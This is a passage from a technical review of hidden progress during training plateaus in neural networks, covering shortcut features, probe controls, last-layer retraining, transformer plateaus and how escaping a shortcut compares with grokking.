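| 4 shortcut inputs | −0.00371 | −0.00012 | −0.00383 |
| 10 hard-feature inputs | +0.00065 | +0.00015 | +0.00080 |
| 7 irrelevant inputs | +0.00065 | −0.00012 | +0.00053 |

About four-fifths of the initial push on the weights of the hard feature's inputs comes from the shortcut, so someone could easily mistake movement in those weights for progress on the hard feature. But the shortcut pushes the weights of the irrelevant inputs by exactly the same amount, so subtracting the push on the irrelevant inputs removes the shortcut's effect. The remaining 0.00027 comes entirely from the hard feature.

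For one neuron, this gives a measure of weight alignment:

$$A(t)=\Big|\operatorname*{mean}_{i\in x_c}\Delta_i(t)-\operatorname*{mean}_{i\in x_u}\Delta_i(t)\Big|,$$

where x_c are the hard feature's inputs, x_u are the irrelevant ones, and Δ_i is how far weight i has moved in the direction of its starting sign. Averages are safer than maxima here because the groups differ in size, and the largest of ten random movements tends to exceed the largest of seven.

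The subtraction has to happen within each neuron, because averaging over all neurons first would cancel the signal. With random starting signs, the pushes from the two features oppose each other in about half of the neurons, and there the hard feature's inputs at first move less than the irrelevant ones (0.00051 against 0.00077). Taking the absolute value prevents the cancellation, but it also makes A positive under pure noise, so a run on random labels is still a useful baseline.

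This measure requires knowing which inputs belong to the hard feature and which belong to neither feature. A cruder alternative would require knowing only when the plateau starts. By then the shortcut's contributions to the gradient should roughly cancel, so the largest weight change since that point, instead of since initialization, should mostly reflect the hard feature. But this works only if the shortcut's weights have settled. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, those weights first grew too large and then shrank, and this alternative would count the shrinkage as progress on the hard feature.

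Neither version is easy to apply to photographs. The truck doesn't occupy the same pixels in every picture, so it has no fixed group of input weights to compare with an irrelevant group. For their image networks, Qiu and colleagues fitted probes to the internal activations instead.

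## Features that can be decoded but are not used

A network on a shortcut plateau gets every counterexample wrong, whether or not it has begun to represent the hard feature. That feature may be absent from the network's activations, or a probe may be able to decode it there while the shortcut still decides the answers. Later, the hard feature may decide them itself. Three measurements together can distinguish these states:

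| State of the hard feature | Network's own balanced accuracy | Accuracy of a new readout fitted to balanced data | Effect of deleting the feature on the network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 50% | no better than on an untrained network | none |
| Decodable but not used | 50% | better than on an untrained network | none |
| Decides the output | close to 100% | close to 100% | accuracy falls |

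A hard feature can also affect the network's output without changing its answers, because answers on counterexamples change only once the feature outweighs the shortcut. Until then, accuracy is the same as if the network had never learned the feature, but a new readout that ignored the shortcut could get every answer right.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found something similar in photographs in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They took a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and trained it further on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy on any combination of bird and background, was 38.4%. Without any retraining, it reached 94% when the same birds were shown on a plain gray background. In a network trained on the usual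 version, which has 5% counterexamples, the output for a full picture was close to the sum of the outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. The bird therefore did affect the output for full pictures, but the background often contributed more.

### Retraining the last layer

The standard test for a decodable feature, used by Qiu and colleagues, is to fit a new readout to balanced data with the other layers frozen and compare its accuracy with the old readout's. Kirichenko and colleagues call this deep feature reweighting. Their version penalizes the absolute size of the new weights, which pushes many of them to zero, and averages ten fits on different balanced subsets to make the result more stable.

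The new readout can also do part of the computation itself. For example, the product of two ±1 inputs can be written as

$$x_1x_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2)-1 .$$

Two hidden neurons that only add the relevant inputs, with opposite signs, are enough to make the product decodable, though neither neuron computes it. Qiu and colleagues give a similar construction that uses k + 1 neurons for a parity of k inputs. A decodable parity may therefore mean only that the hidden layer has learned which inputs are relevant, though this is still the hard part of learning parity.

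In the parity networks, retraining on balanced data left the readout with almost no weight on the shortcut neurons. The average readout weight fell from 0.97 to 0.01 on shortcut neurons and from 1.53 to 0.57 on hard-feature neurons.

### Whether the decoded curve rises first

A decodable feature is a useful progress measure only if it becomes decodable before the network's behavior changes. To track this during training, Qiu and colleagues used the *decoded correlation*, the correlation between a feature and the answers of a readout newly fitted to predict it. It is on the same scale as the correlation they computed from the network's own answers.

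Retraining consistently improved performance on the hard feature, and the gain was largest early in training. While both curves are rising, the decoded curve is higher, so it reaches any given level first. But the paper doesn't report how many epochs earlier this happens for any of its data sets, and the gap in height doesn't show that the decoded curve started to rise first.

On parity, the early gain fits hidden progress during a shortcut plateau. Their theory also predicts this gain, because changing the readout should help most when the correlation is strong and the network is not yet confident in the hard feature. It is unclear whether the feature becomes decodable halfway through the plateau or just before it ends. They refitted the readout only once per epoch (about every 156 steps), so a lead shorter than that would not be visible. With 2,000 test examples, chance alone moves the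 accuracy by about one percentage point, so very weak decodability would also be hard to detect.

On staircase data, the network learns both features together, so there is no plateau during which the decoded curve could rise without a change in the network's output. Retraining the readout also recovered less of the lost accuracy there. In the harder staircase test, it raised balanced accuracy only from 78% to 81%, compared with 88% from balanced training, so most of the deficit lay in the hidden layers. On the pictures that combined cats or dogs with trucks or cars, retraining the readout raised accuracy from 69% to 78%, closing about half of the gap to the 85% from balanced training.

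Pretrained image networks give no useful lead time, because the hard feature is often highly decodable before training on the new data begins. Networks that start from random weights avoid this problem, but on Waterbirds they never learned the bird feature. For images that combine a digit with a truck or a car, the paper plots both curves for randomly initialized networks but again reports no lead time.

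### Photographs and colored digits

Most evidence from photographs comes from finished networks, so it shows whether a feature is decodable but not when it became so. Kirichenko and colleagues reported these worst-group accuracies:

| Data | Starting weights | Original readout | Retrained readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | pretrained on ImageNet | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Waterbirds | random | 6.9% | 53.9% |
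| CelebA | pretrained on ImageNet | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| CelebA | random | 39.8% | 85.0% |

The first row is weak evidence that the network learned about birds while relying on backgrounds. A new readout on the ImageNet network, with no further training of its other layers, already reached 88.7%, so training on Waterbirds added only about four points. With random starting weights, the retrained readout did little better than guessing.

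*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) reports the same problem with other pretrained networks. One large network scored 94% on Waterbirds with only a new readout, and 94.3% after its other layers were also trained on the data. The paper concludes that Waterbirds should not be a primary test of feature learning.

They also compared ordinary training with group DRO, a method that uses group labels to minimize the loss on the worst-off group. On Waterbirds, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 90.6%. With new readouts, the ordinarily trained network scored 91.1% and the group DRO network scored 90.0%, so group DRO had mostly improved the readout rather than the features below it. The length of training also had little effect on accuracy with a new readout. When that accuracy is high from the start and barely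 changes, it can't be used to predict a later shift.

CelebA is better evidence that training creates a decodable feature, since retraining worked well even on a network that started from random weights. But gender is not strictly a shortcut there, because about 44% of the training pictures show women who are not blond and 14% show blond women, so the network has to learn hair color to tell them apart. Balanced retraining also raises the share of blond people from 15% to 50%, which makes the readout more likely to predict "blond". Part of the gain for blond men could come from this change alone.

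*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) tests how much the balance of the held-out data matters. The experiments varied the ratio of minority to majority examples separately in the training data and the held-out data, keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining helped substantially only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. Accuracy after retraining was close to that of a whole network trained at the same ratio.

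This qualifies earlier reports that retraining on equally unbalanced data also helps. Qiu and colleagues saw this improvement, but they used a strong penalty on the readout weights, while Hill and colleagues used no explicit penalty. On medical images, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that retraining could improve worst-group accuracy but left the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

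Colored digits are a cleaner case, because the network starts from random weights and the experimenter controls λ. Kirichenko and colleagues sorted digits into five classes, each with its own usual color. At λ = 0.95, retraining the readout raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6%, close to the 94.5% of a network trained without the correlation. At λ = 0.995, it raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 80.4%. The original network therefore misclassified every example in at least one group, even though its activations held most of the information needed to classify them.

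At λ = 1, where the data contain no counterexamples, the new readout still scored 77.3%. In that case, training puts almost no pressure on the network to learn the digit's shape once it has learned the color. Some of this accuracy probably comes from shape information that passes through the layers whether or not training favors it. The rise from 77.3% to 91.6% at λ = 0.95 is therefore better evidence of learning than the high scores themselves.

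### When an easy feature suppresses a hard one

Training can also make a feature less decodable. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image networks to classify objects by color, shape or texture. After training, probes decoded the target feature more accurately than before, unless they had already decoded it perfectly. They decoded the other features less accurately than before, though still above chance.

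Training sometimes made a feature less decodable even when it predicted the label perfectly. When color and shape each determined the label, color was nearly perfectly decodable from AlexNet, an image network, but shape was less decodable in some layers than it had been before training. The order of preference was color, then shape, then texture, which matched the order of their decodability in the untrained network.

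Another experiment resembles the shortcut data more closely. Each input had 32 binary values. Half of them carried an easy feature that a single linear layer could extract, and the other half carried a hard feature that required an exclusive-or (the two-input version of parity). The hard feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, but the network still preferred the easy feature when that was correct only 80% of the time.

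Probes could reliably decode the hard feature only when the network was using it, and more powerful nonlinear probes did little better. These networks therefore showed no clear state in which the hard feature was decodable but unused. A probe could still recover single inputs from the unused half with about 80% accuracy, so the network had kept much of the information needed to compute the hard feature, even though it had lost the relevant combination of inputs.

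Kirichenko and colleagues agree that such cases can be constructed, but reply that networks still represent the hard feature well in many practical settings. In their experiments, the hard feature was decodable if λ was below 1 or the two features were similar enough in difficulty. The binary experiment shows that λ below 1 is not always enough, since the easy feature there was wrong on a fifth of the examples.

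The amount of training data is one likely reason for the difference. Hermann and Lampinen used only 256 examples in the binary experiment. When the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, it was wrong on about 51 of them. Their network had more than 50,000 weights, so it could memorize those examples. The hard feature was also wrong on about 26 examples, so the network had some exceptions to memorize even if it learned that feature. By contrast, the main parity runs by Qiu and colleagues used new examples throughout training, and the hard feature always determined the label.

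A hard feature is therefore more likely to become decodable when there are many counterexamples, the feature explains them reliably, and memorizing them is difficult. A model can also learn the feature during pretraining. The experiments differ in several of these conditions at once, so they don't show how much each one matters.

After a network switches from a strong shortcut to the hard feature, the shortcut may likewise remain decodable but have less influence. Qiu and colleagues found that, at λ around 0.6, the shortcut became less decodable as the network learned the hard feature. When the correlation was strong, the shortcut stayed decodable even after long training. Hermann and Lampinen saw a related pattern in image networks. Training suppressed or preserved a partly predictive feature at most correlation strengths, but slightly enhanced it when it matched the label 90% of the time.

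### Controls for probes

A probe can also succeed on an untrained network, so its accuracy after training should be compared with its accuracy on the same architecture before training. In one data set from Hermann and Lampinen, each picture showed a large letter made of small copies of another letter. Probes on an untrained AlexNet identified each letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by chance. On tasks like this, a probe accuracy of 60% after training would not be evidence of learning.

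The right baseline also depends on the task. For a ten-input parity, a linear probe's accuracy should start near 50%, because random hidden neurons carry almost no linearly usable information about the parity. In a staircase, however, the first input alone predicts the label better than chance. At degree 14, a probe that recovered only this input from random neurons would be right about 60% of the time. A decoded curve for a staircase should therefore include a point from before the first training step.

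A linear probe can fit labels that have nothing to do with the network's features. ResNet-50 passes 2,048 numbers to its last layer, so a linear probe on them can usually fit 2,000 examples perfectly even if the labels are random. Scoring the probe on examples it was not fitted to guards against mistaking this for a real feature, and fitting a control probe to random labels reveals the problem.

As a stricter control, Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network only on pictures of the digits 0 and 1, then fitted a new readout to pictures that joined one of these digits to something harder. The readout reached 92.5% on 7s and 9s, 92.1% on coats and dresses, and 61.4% on cars and trucks. Networks trained on the joined pictures did better in every case when λ was 0.95 or 0.99. At λ = 1, they were clearly better only on the 7s and 9s, at about 99%. For clothing and vehicles at λ = 1, decodability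 was therefore no evidence that the network had learned more about the hard feature than digit training alone provides.

Another objection is that the balanced labels give the new readout information that was scarce or missing in training, namely which feature to follow. The experiments by Hill and colleagues show how much this information matters for the final accuracy. But the labels cannot add a feature to frozen activations. Fitting the same kind of readout with the same labels to an untrained network shows how much accuracy is possible without training the network. Repeating the test at each checkpoint is even more useful for detecting hidden progress, because the labels stay the same while the activations change. If accuracy rises between checkpoints by more than the noise, the labels cannot explain the rise.

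Kirichenko and colleagues also trained all the layers from scratch on the balanced set. Worst-group accuracy was 35.6% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA, well below the results with a new readout on a pretrained and fine-tuned network, so the balanced labels alone were not enough to produce those results. Training from scratch is a weaker control than fitting a new readout on an untrained network, because learning a whole image network from a small set is much harder than fitting one layer.

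A probe can also miss a feature that is present. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that linear probes have their own preference for easy features. A common probe penalizes the sum of its squared weights. If the activations vary by s_k in direction k, and that direction contributes v_k to the output in units of its typical variation, the penalty is

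$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{s_k^2}.$$

If the shortcut varies five times as much as the hard feature, it can make the same contribution to a probe's output with a weight one-fifth as large, so the penalty on the squared weight is 25 times smaller. A probe fitted to biased data may therefore follow the shortcut even when the hard feature is just as easy to decode.

*Whitening* removes this preference by rescaling the activations so that all directions vary equally and are uncorrelated. Holstege and colleagues tested it on 1,000 artificial examples with λ = 0.9 and a shortcut five times as large as the hard feature. With fewer noise inputs than examples, a whitened probe was almost perfect on balanced data, although it was trained only on biased labels. It still did much better than an ordinary probe when noise inputs outnumbered examples. Whitening is therefore a useful check when an ordinary probe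 detects nothing or when balanced labels are unavailable, but it can magnify unimportant directions when there are about as many inputs as examples.

None of these controls shows that the network uses the feature. Showing that requires changing the activations and checking whether the network's own answers change. Qiu and colleagues ran a related test on Waterbirds. They found 135 nodes with large weights in a readout retrained to identify the bird and 72 with large weights in one retrained to identify the background. Removing the six nodes in both groups lowered the bird readout's accuracy from about 92% to 89%, so that readout relied mostly on nodes that did not have large weights in the background readout.

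That test changed only the retrained readout. Removing the bird nodes from the original network at successive checkpoints could show when the network starts to use the bird feature. If the feature is decodable but unused, removing it should leave the answers unchanged, though the loss may rise slightly. Once the feature decides the answers, removing it should sharply reduce balanced accuracy. A control that removes the same number of other nodes would show whether the drop comes from losing that feature or from general damage to the network.

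## Transformers that solve part of a task first

Most of the evidence so far comes from parities, modular addition and images with an added cue. Transformers trained on other kinds of sequences also go through long plateaus, and researchers have found internal progress during them. In most of these experiments, the data contain no shortcut, and the network is stuck because it has solved only part of the task. Experiments on random chains of symbols come closer to a true shortcut plateau.

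### Sums over a moving window

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head, the part that decides how much each position in a sequence draws on earlier ones. The input was a list of 16 numbers from 1 to 16. The first output copies the first number, and each later output adds two neighbors modulo 17:

$$y_1=x_1,\qquad y_i=(x_{i-1}+x_i)\bmod 17 .$$

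A list that starts 5, 14, 3 gives 5, 2, 0. Every training step used 256 new lists.

The network quickly learned to copy the first number, then stalled. Each remaining output depends on two inputs, and knowing one of them rules out only one of the 17 possible answers, so finding half of the relevant inputs barely helps, as with parity. A network that copies the first number and guesses the rest gets about 12% of the outputs right.

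The stalled network also repeated itself. Within about 50 steps, 80% of its outputs matched the next one, compared with about 6% in correct answers. Its hidden states (the internal activations at each position) became nearly parallel at every output position except the first, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means the same direction. Neither pattern was present at the start of training. When the correct answer was the first number repeated, the loss had no noticeable plateau, which suggests that repetition is easy to learn. In a running-total task where correct outputs never repeat back to back, the network still used only a few distinct numbers.

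To look for progress during the stall, Gopalani and Hu measured how much attention goes to the right places. Let A_ij be the attention that position i pays to position j, and Ω the set of pairs that the correct solution uses. Their measure is

$$\mathrm{APM}=\frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega}|A_{ij}|}{\sum_{(i,j)}|A_{ij}|}.$$

The attention measure climbed gradually from near 0 to near 0.8, compared with about 0.08 for attention spread evenly over all earlier positions. The measure rose noticeably between steps 50 and 150, while the loss was barely falling. Repetition and similarity between hidden states declined over the same steps.

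They then intervened on attention during training. Multiplying it by 10 at the correct positions shortened the plateau, and the similarity peaked briefly at about 0.6 instead of 0.95. Multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened the plateau. This shows that attention matters, but the multiplication also directly changes the network's outputs and gradients, regardless of what the network has learned.

In a second, more convincing test, the researchers copied the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input symbols) and the attention weights from a fully trained network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers from scratch. Those layers learned the task quickly, without a marked plateau. The plateau remained long when they instead copied the layers after attention, or only the embeddings and output layer. The network therefore spends most of the plateau learning which parts of the input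 to attend to.

The attention measure changes early and tracks something that controls how long the plateau lasts, but computing it requires knowing Ω. Repetition and similarity can be computed without knowing Ω, but they show only that the network is leaving its repetitive state, not which solution it is approaching.

None of this involves a shortcut, because there are no examples on which an easy rule fails. Copying is always right for the first output and does not apply to the others. The same kind of partial solution appeared in other tasks. When adding numbers of up to four digits, for example, the network first learned the leading digit, which is 1 if the sum is at least 10,000 and 0 otherwise.

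### Carry bits and other quiet features

In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on ten tasks and looked for the intermediate results that a textbook algorithm would compute. The tasks included binary addition and multiplication, searching a graph, and finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. The 18,544 training runs varied in model size, learning rate and amount of computation, and no run used an example twice.

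On six of the ten tasks, the best loss achievable with a given amount of computation stayed flat or fell slowly as computation increased, then dropped steeply. Single training runs showed similar drops. Problem size matters, since the largest-sum task showed no such drop for lists of 16 numbers or fewer.

Binary addition shows how a network can learn something useful without lowering its loss. The network writes the sum one bit at a time, starting with the least significant. Each output bit is the parity of three bits, the two input bits in that column and the carry from the previous column, so it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A network that has computed the carry but has only one of the two input bits still gets the output bit right only half the time. Naidu and colleagues suggest that the loss may stay flat because the network needs all three bits to do better than chance.

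The researchers fitted linear probes to the activations at every layer and position, using 10,000 examples that the network had not trained on, and fitted the same probes to untrained networks as a baseline. The probes could decode carries in the early columns before the loss began to fall. This held across runs with increasing computation and within single runs. The paper calls features that appear this early *quiet features*. Graph search also had quiet features, but those at later positions appeared first.

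As with parity, though, the probe may be calculating the last part itself, because the carry is just the majority of three bits. The early signal could therefore mean that attention has started to gather the right inputs, which would fit the moving-window results.

To test whether the networks use these features, the researchers removed the direction found by each probe and compared the damage with that from removing random directions.

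| Task | Feature removed | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | carry | −41.2 |
| Addition, 32 bits | carry | −50.4 |
| Addition, 64 bits | carry | −75.1 |
| Addition, 16 bits | next bit of the first number | 0.0 |
| Addition, 32 bits | next bit of the first number | −92.7 |
| Addition, 64 bits | next bit of the first number | −6.4 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | carry | −20.3 |
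| Graph search | points waiting to be visited | −43.6 |
| Largest sum | whether the previous number is negative | −4.1 |

The carry results are consistent across sizes, but those for the next input bit are erratic. At 16 bits, the probe could read that bit, but removing the bit's direction did no harm. Naidu and colleagues report in an extended version of the paper that removing the carry at 16 bits raised the loss from almost zero to only 0.03, so a few wrong bits must have been enough to spoil many whole sums.

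As with the key frequencies in modular addition, removing a feature from a finished network doesn't show that the feature caused the earlier drop in loss. After the drop, many quiet features became harder to decode, though they were still easier to decode than in an untrained network. Naidu and colleagues suggest that the networks may have switched to other representations. If so, the representation of the carry that probes find during the plateau may not be the one that the finished network uses.

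### From symbol frequencies to symbol pairs

The closest match to a shortcut plateau comes from *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* by Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024). They trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in a *Markov chain*, a random sequence in which the odds for each symbol depend only on the symbol before it. Every training sequence came from a new chain with its own odds, so the transformer had to estimate those odds from the sequence itself.

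Suppose a chain has two symbols, A and B. After an A, the next symbol is A 90% of the time, and after a B, it is A 20% of the time. Two-thirds of a long sequence will be A. A simple predictor counts symbols and always gives A a probability of 67%, so its average loss is 0.64 nats. A better one counts what followed each earlier copy of the current symbol. It gives A a probability of 90% after an A and 20% after a B, and its average loss is 0.38 nats.

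The transformers began by giving every symbol equal probability, then moved to the frequency solution, stayed near it for a long time and finally switched to the pair solution. During the plateau, their loss matched that of the frequency solution. Edelman and colleagues also compared the networks' predicted probabilities with those of each solution, which is stronger evidence than a matching loss. The predictions were closer to the frequency solution during the plateau and moved from it toward the pair solution around the second drop in loss. When the next symbol depended on the previous two, the networks went through frequencies, pairs and triples in turn.

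Frequencies resemble a shortcut because they are easy to learn and helpful on average, but not enough for the best prediction. The match is imperfect because the next symbol is random, so no feature fully determines it. There is also no clear set of counterexamples. Instead, the frequency solution gives probabilities that are too high after some symbols and too low after others.

To test whether the simpler solution delayed the better one, Edelman and colleagues varied how much the frequencies revealed about the next symbol. When frequencies were useless, the networks learned pairs much faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain. They conclude that the simpler solution may delay the better one.

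The caution is justified, because changing the chains also strengthened the pair signal. In the original two-symbol chains, the probability that the next symbol is A differs by 0.33 on average depending on whether the current symbol is A or B. In the chains where frequencies are useless, the average difference is about 0.5. Some of the faster learning could come from this larger difference. A cleaner test would make the frequencies useless while keeping the pair signal equally strong.

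To see what grows in the meantime, they analyzed a simplified model with two sets of weights. The weights v determine how far back to look, and the weights W determine which symbols count as a match.

| | Position weights v | Matching weights W |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency solution | look at the position itself | treat all symbols as matching |
| Pair solution | look one position back | match only identical symbols |

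In the first training step, the entries of W for identical symbols grow about four times as much as the others, which favors the pair solution. But in v, the weight for the current position grows the most, as in the frequency solution. The weight for looking one position back becomes the largest only after the second step. How strongly training pushes v toward the pair solution depends on how far W has moved toward it, so each part of the solution helps the other grow. In the simplified parity network, a similar dependence between weights kept growth slow and invisible for most of training.

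Full transformers showed some signs of the same order, though less clearly. They also showed a side effect that the simplified model predicts: shortly before the second drop in loss, the first layer began to attend more to tokens an odd number of positions back, although only attending one position back is useful. This pattern appears only slightly before the behavior changes. The simplified model spent little or no time at the frequency solution, so it explains the order of events better than it explains the length of the plateau.

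*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) proves that, in another simplified transformer, weights that implement one of the simpler solutions get almost no gradient, and that this gradient approaches zero as the sequences get longer and the weights get larger. A network near these weights should therefore change slowly, even without noise in its gradients. The theorem doesn't show which weights grow as the network leaves this region.

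Other recent work tracks the parts of the solution separately. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) predicts that when the data do not directly drive the growth of one part of a circuit, that part grows only through its connection to another part that grows steadily. It also describes a race between a memorizing and a generalizing circuit. When the generalizing circuit was slowed, it needed more varied training data to win. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) trained a three-layer transformer on symbol pairs with 12 random seeds and plotted the strength of seven circuit parts alongside the loss. Three different circuits can solve this task, and the parts that grow together indicate which circuit is winning. A measure designed for one circuit could therefore miss progress in a run that ends up with another.

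### Abilities that ordinary prompts do not elicit

A network may also have an ability that its normal inputs do not yet bring out. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, studied this in a diffusion model, a type of image generator. They trained it on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked it for small blue ones, which were not in its training data.

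At first, the model produced something close to one of the familiar combinations. With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs began to draw small blue circles reliably after about 8,000 steps, and others never did. Two other methods worked in all five runs from about step 6,000. One added or subtracted the model's internal component for a color, and the other exaggerated the color in the prompt, for example by changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7).

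These methods failed before about step 6,000, so something in the model must have changed by then. This suggests that the methods don't supply the missing ability themselves. Park and colleagues also took the part of the model that processes prompts from the end of a successful run and inserted it into earlier checkpoints. Ordinary prompts then began to work at about the same training step as the other two methods. Later training therefore seems mainly to connect prompts to an ability the model already has.

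A similar gap appeared on the CelebA portraits. The training data contained no women with hats, and ordinary prompts never produced one within 2 million training steps. Changing the model's internal activations produced such images from about step 500,000.

These results differ from gradual hidden progress in one respect. Park and colleagues report that the ability itself appears suddenly, even when they test for it through the activations, and they contrast this with the slow growth that others measured during grokking. However, they scored pictures as right or wrong, which can make steady improvement look sudden. The experiment is therefore better evidence for when the ability appeared than against slow growth beforehand.

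### Breakthroughs that cancel out in the average

A loss curve can also be flat because changes on different examples cancel out. If the loss falls by 0.2 on sums that need a carry and rises by 0.2 on equally many that don't, the average stays the same. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra split the loss by example and by direction in weight space, using a method they call POLCA (projection-oriented loss change allocation).

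Between two checkpoints, the weights move from θ_t to θ_{t+1}. For an example x and a direction b of length 1, the method multiplies the slope of the loss along b by the distance moved along b:

$$L(x;\theta_{t+1})-L(x;\theta_t)\;\approx\;\sum_b \langle b,\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b,\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle .$$

The full version adds a correction for curvature. The directions are those in which the loss has the highest curvature at successive checkpoints. Summing one term over training gives a curve for each example and direction. An algorithm then groups examples with similar curves, so nobody has to specify in advance which skills to look for.

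POLCA was tested on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the sums with a carry, which made up at most 51% of any group. With POLCA, the purest group was 97% carries. POLCA also produces many more groups, so one of them is more likely to be pure by chance. But the second direction examined gave a group with 90% carries on its own, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

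About 36% of the POLCA groups had a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss was already flat. Grouping by ordinary loss found no breakthroughs that late. This is good evidence that an average can conceal sudden changes, but the loss here stays flat through the end of training, rather than on a plateau that ends when a new ability appears. Kangaslahti and colleagues also built their list of directions from checkpoints across the whole run and dropped those along which the loss rose overall, so they were using the method to explain a completed run.

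They also applied it to a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Some groups matched recognizable grammar, such as the comma that closes a parenthetical phrase. These labels are less certain than those for the carries, because the researchers chose them partly by reading the examples nearest the center of each group.

### Language-model pretraining

The interventions on attention, the removal of carry bits and the test of whether frequencies delay pairs all used small models trained on one narrow task. Language models learn from a broad mixture of text, so their loss averages over many skills and may not show a plateau in one of them. The evidence for language models consists mostly of parallels with the small experiments.

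Gopalani and Hu found similar repetition in early checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Within a few training steps, the similarity between hidden states rose from between 0.4 and 0.65 to above 0.9, and the models often repeated a single symbol. In OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion parameters, the similarity was 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. Gopalani and Hu did not track an attention measure in these models or test whether changing the attention sped up learning.

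Language models also first learn the frequencies of single words and then of pairs, and *Position* adds that triples come next. This is the same order as in the Markov chain experiments, but it doesn't show that the simpler statistics delay the learning of the more complex ones.

The most detailed look at features during pretraining is *Features have life history. And we should care* by Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026). They applied sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many features of which only a few are active at once, to seven checkpoints of two Pythia models, and picked out about 50 long-lived features in each model. In the smaller model (160 million parameters), 73% of these features were already present at step 1,000 of 143,000, when the loss was still above 5 nats (it ended near 2.9). In the larger model (410 million parameters), 59% were present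 at that step.

This early appearance follows partly from how Stecher and colleagues chose the features. A feature had to be stable at four or more of the six checkpoints after the start, so it had to exist by step 40,000. About a third of the chosen features were also weakly active before training. The features do matter to the finished model, since removing all 51 from the smaller model raised its loss by 0.90 nats, while removing a similar number of narrow features had no clear effect.

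Another of their experiments is closer to the idea of a feature that exists before it is useful. By step 1,000, the long-lived features already responded to much the same text as they would at the end of training, but the directions in which they acted on the rest of the network were still far from final. When Stecher and colleagues put those early directions into the finished smaller model, its loss rose by 0.96 nats, about as much as when they removed the features. The features therefore responded to the right text long before they had the right effect on predictions. However, the model's loss was falling during this time, so the delay did not produce a plateau.

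## How leaving a shortcut compares with grokking

Leaving a shortcut and grokking look alike in the network's behavior, which changes late in both cases. Training first finds an easily learned solution that lowers the loss. A better solution then grows slowly while the first still determines the network's answers. This happens in transformers that learn modular addition and in parity networks with a shortcut.

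The resemblance could be superficial, because a shortcut is a rule, while a network that groks starts with memorized answers. The better solution may also keep developing for different reasons in the two cases. If so, a remedy that speeds up grokking might not help a network that relies on a shortcut.

### Three plateaus on one task

Parity allows a direct comparison because the same hard feature can produce either pattern. Barak and colleagues trained networks with weight decay on small, fixed sets of parity examples, varying only the number of examples. On intermediate-sized sets, the networks reliably grokked, fitting the training data long before they generalized.

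*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) gives a case with 40 inputs, three of them relevant. A two-layer network with 1,000 hidden neurons grokked when trained on 1,200 examples. It fitted the labels before it learned the product, even though 1,200 examples are far more than enough to identify the relevant inputs. With 5,000 examples it did not grok, but that run also used a different output scale and learning rate. A transformer trained on 1,000 examples grokked less reliably, in one of three runs.

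The table compares what happens during the wait in three versions of the task.

| | New data, no shortcut | New data, shortcut at λ = 0.9 | Small fixed set, no shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 50% | 90% | about 100% |
| Accuracy on new data from the same source | 50% | 90% | about 50% |
| Basis of the answers | none | the short parity | memorized labels |
| What makes the hard feature grow | loss on all examples | loss that the shortcut leaves, half of it from counterexamples | weight decay or a small remaining loss |

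According to Jeffares and van der Schaar, researchers tend to call a curve grokking if the gap between training and test performance lasts a long time, test performance then improves abruptly, and training accuracy is near perfect. A shortcut plateau doesn't meet the last condition because the network still makes training errors. These errors show that the network has more to learn and supply the gradient for learning it, whereas a network that has memorized its training set makes no such errors.

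Memorizing answers doesn't help if every batch contains new examples, but a shortcut still works on 90% of them. This is why Qiu and colleagues saw shortcut plateaus even in runs that never repeated an example.

Weight decay is a less clear difference between leaving a shortcut and grokking. The modular addition networks of Nanda and colleagues never generalized without regularization, while the parity networks of Qiu and colleagues left their shortcuts without weight decay. But some networks also grok without weight decay, as Power and colleagues showed with a network trained on division, so something else must be able to drive grokking.

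### Earlier accounts of grokking

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) studied grokking on sparse parity. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) describes Merrill et al.'s explanation as a competition between a dense part of the network that memorizes and a sparse part that generalizes. Networks with a shortcut divide in a similar way, with some neurons for the shortcut and others for the hard feature. But a competition between two parts doesn't explain why the slower one eventually wins.

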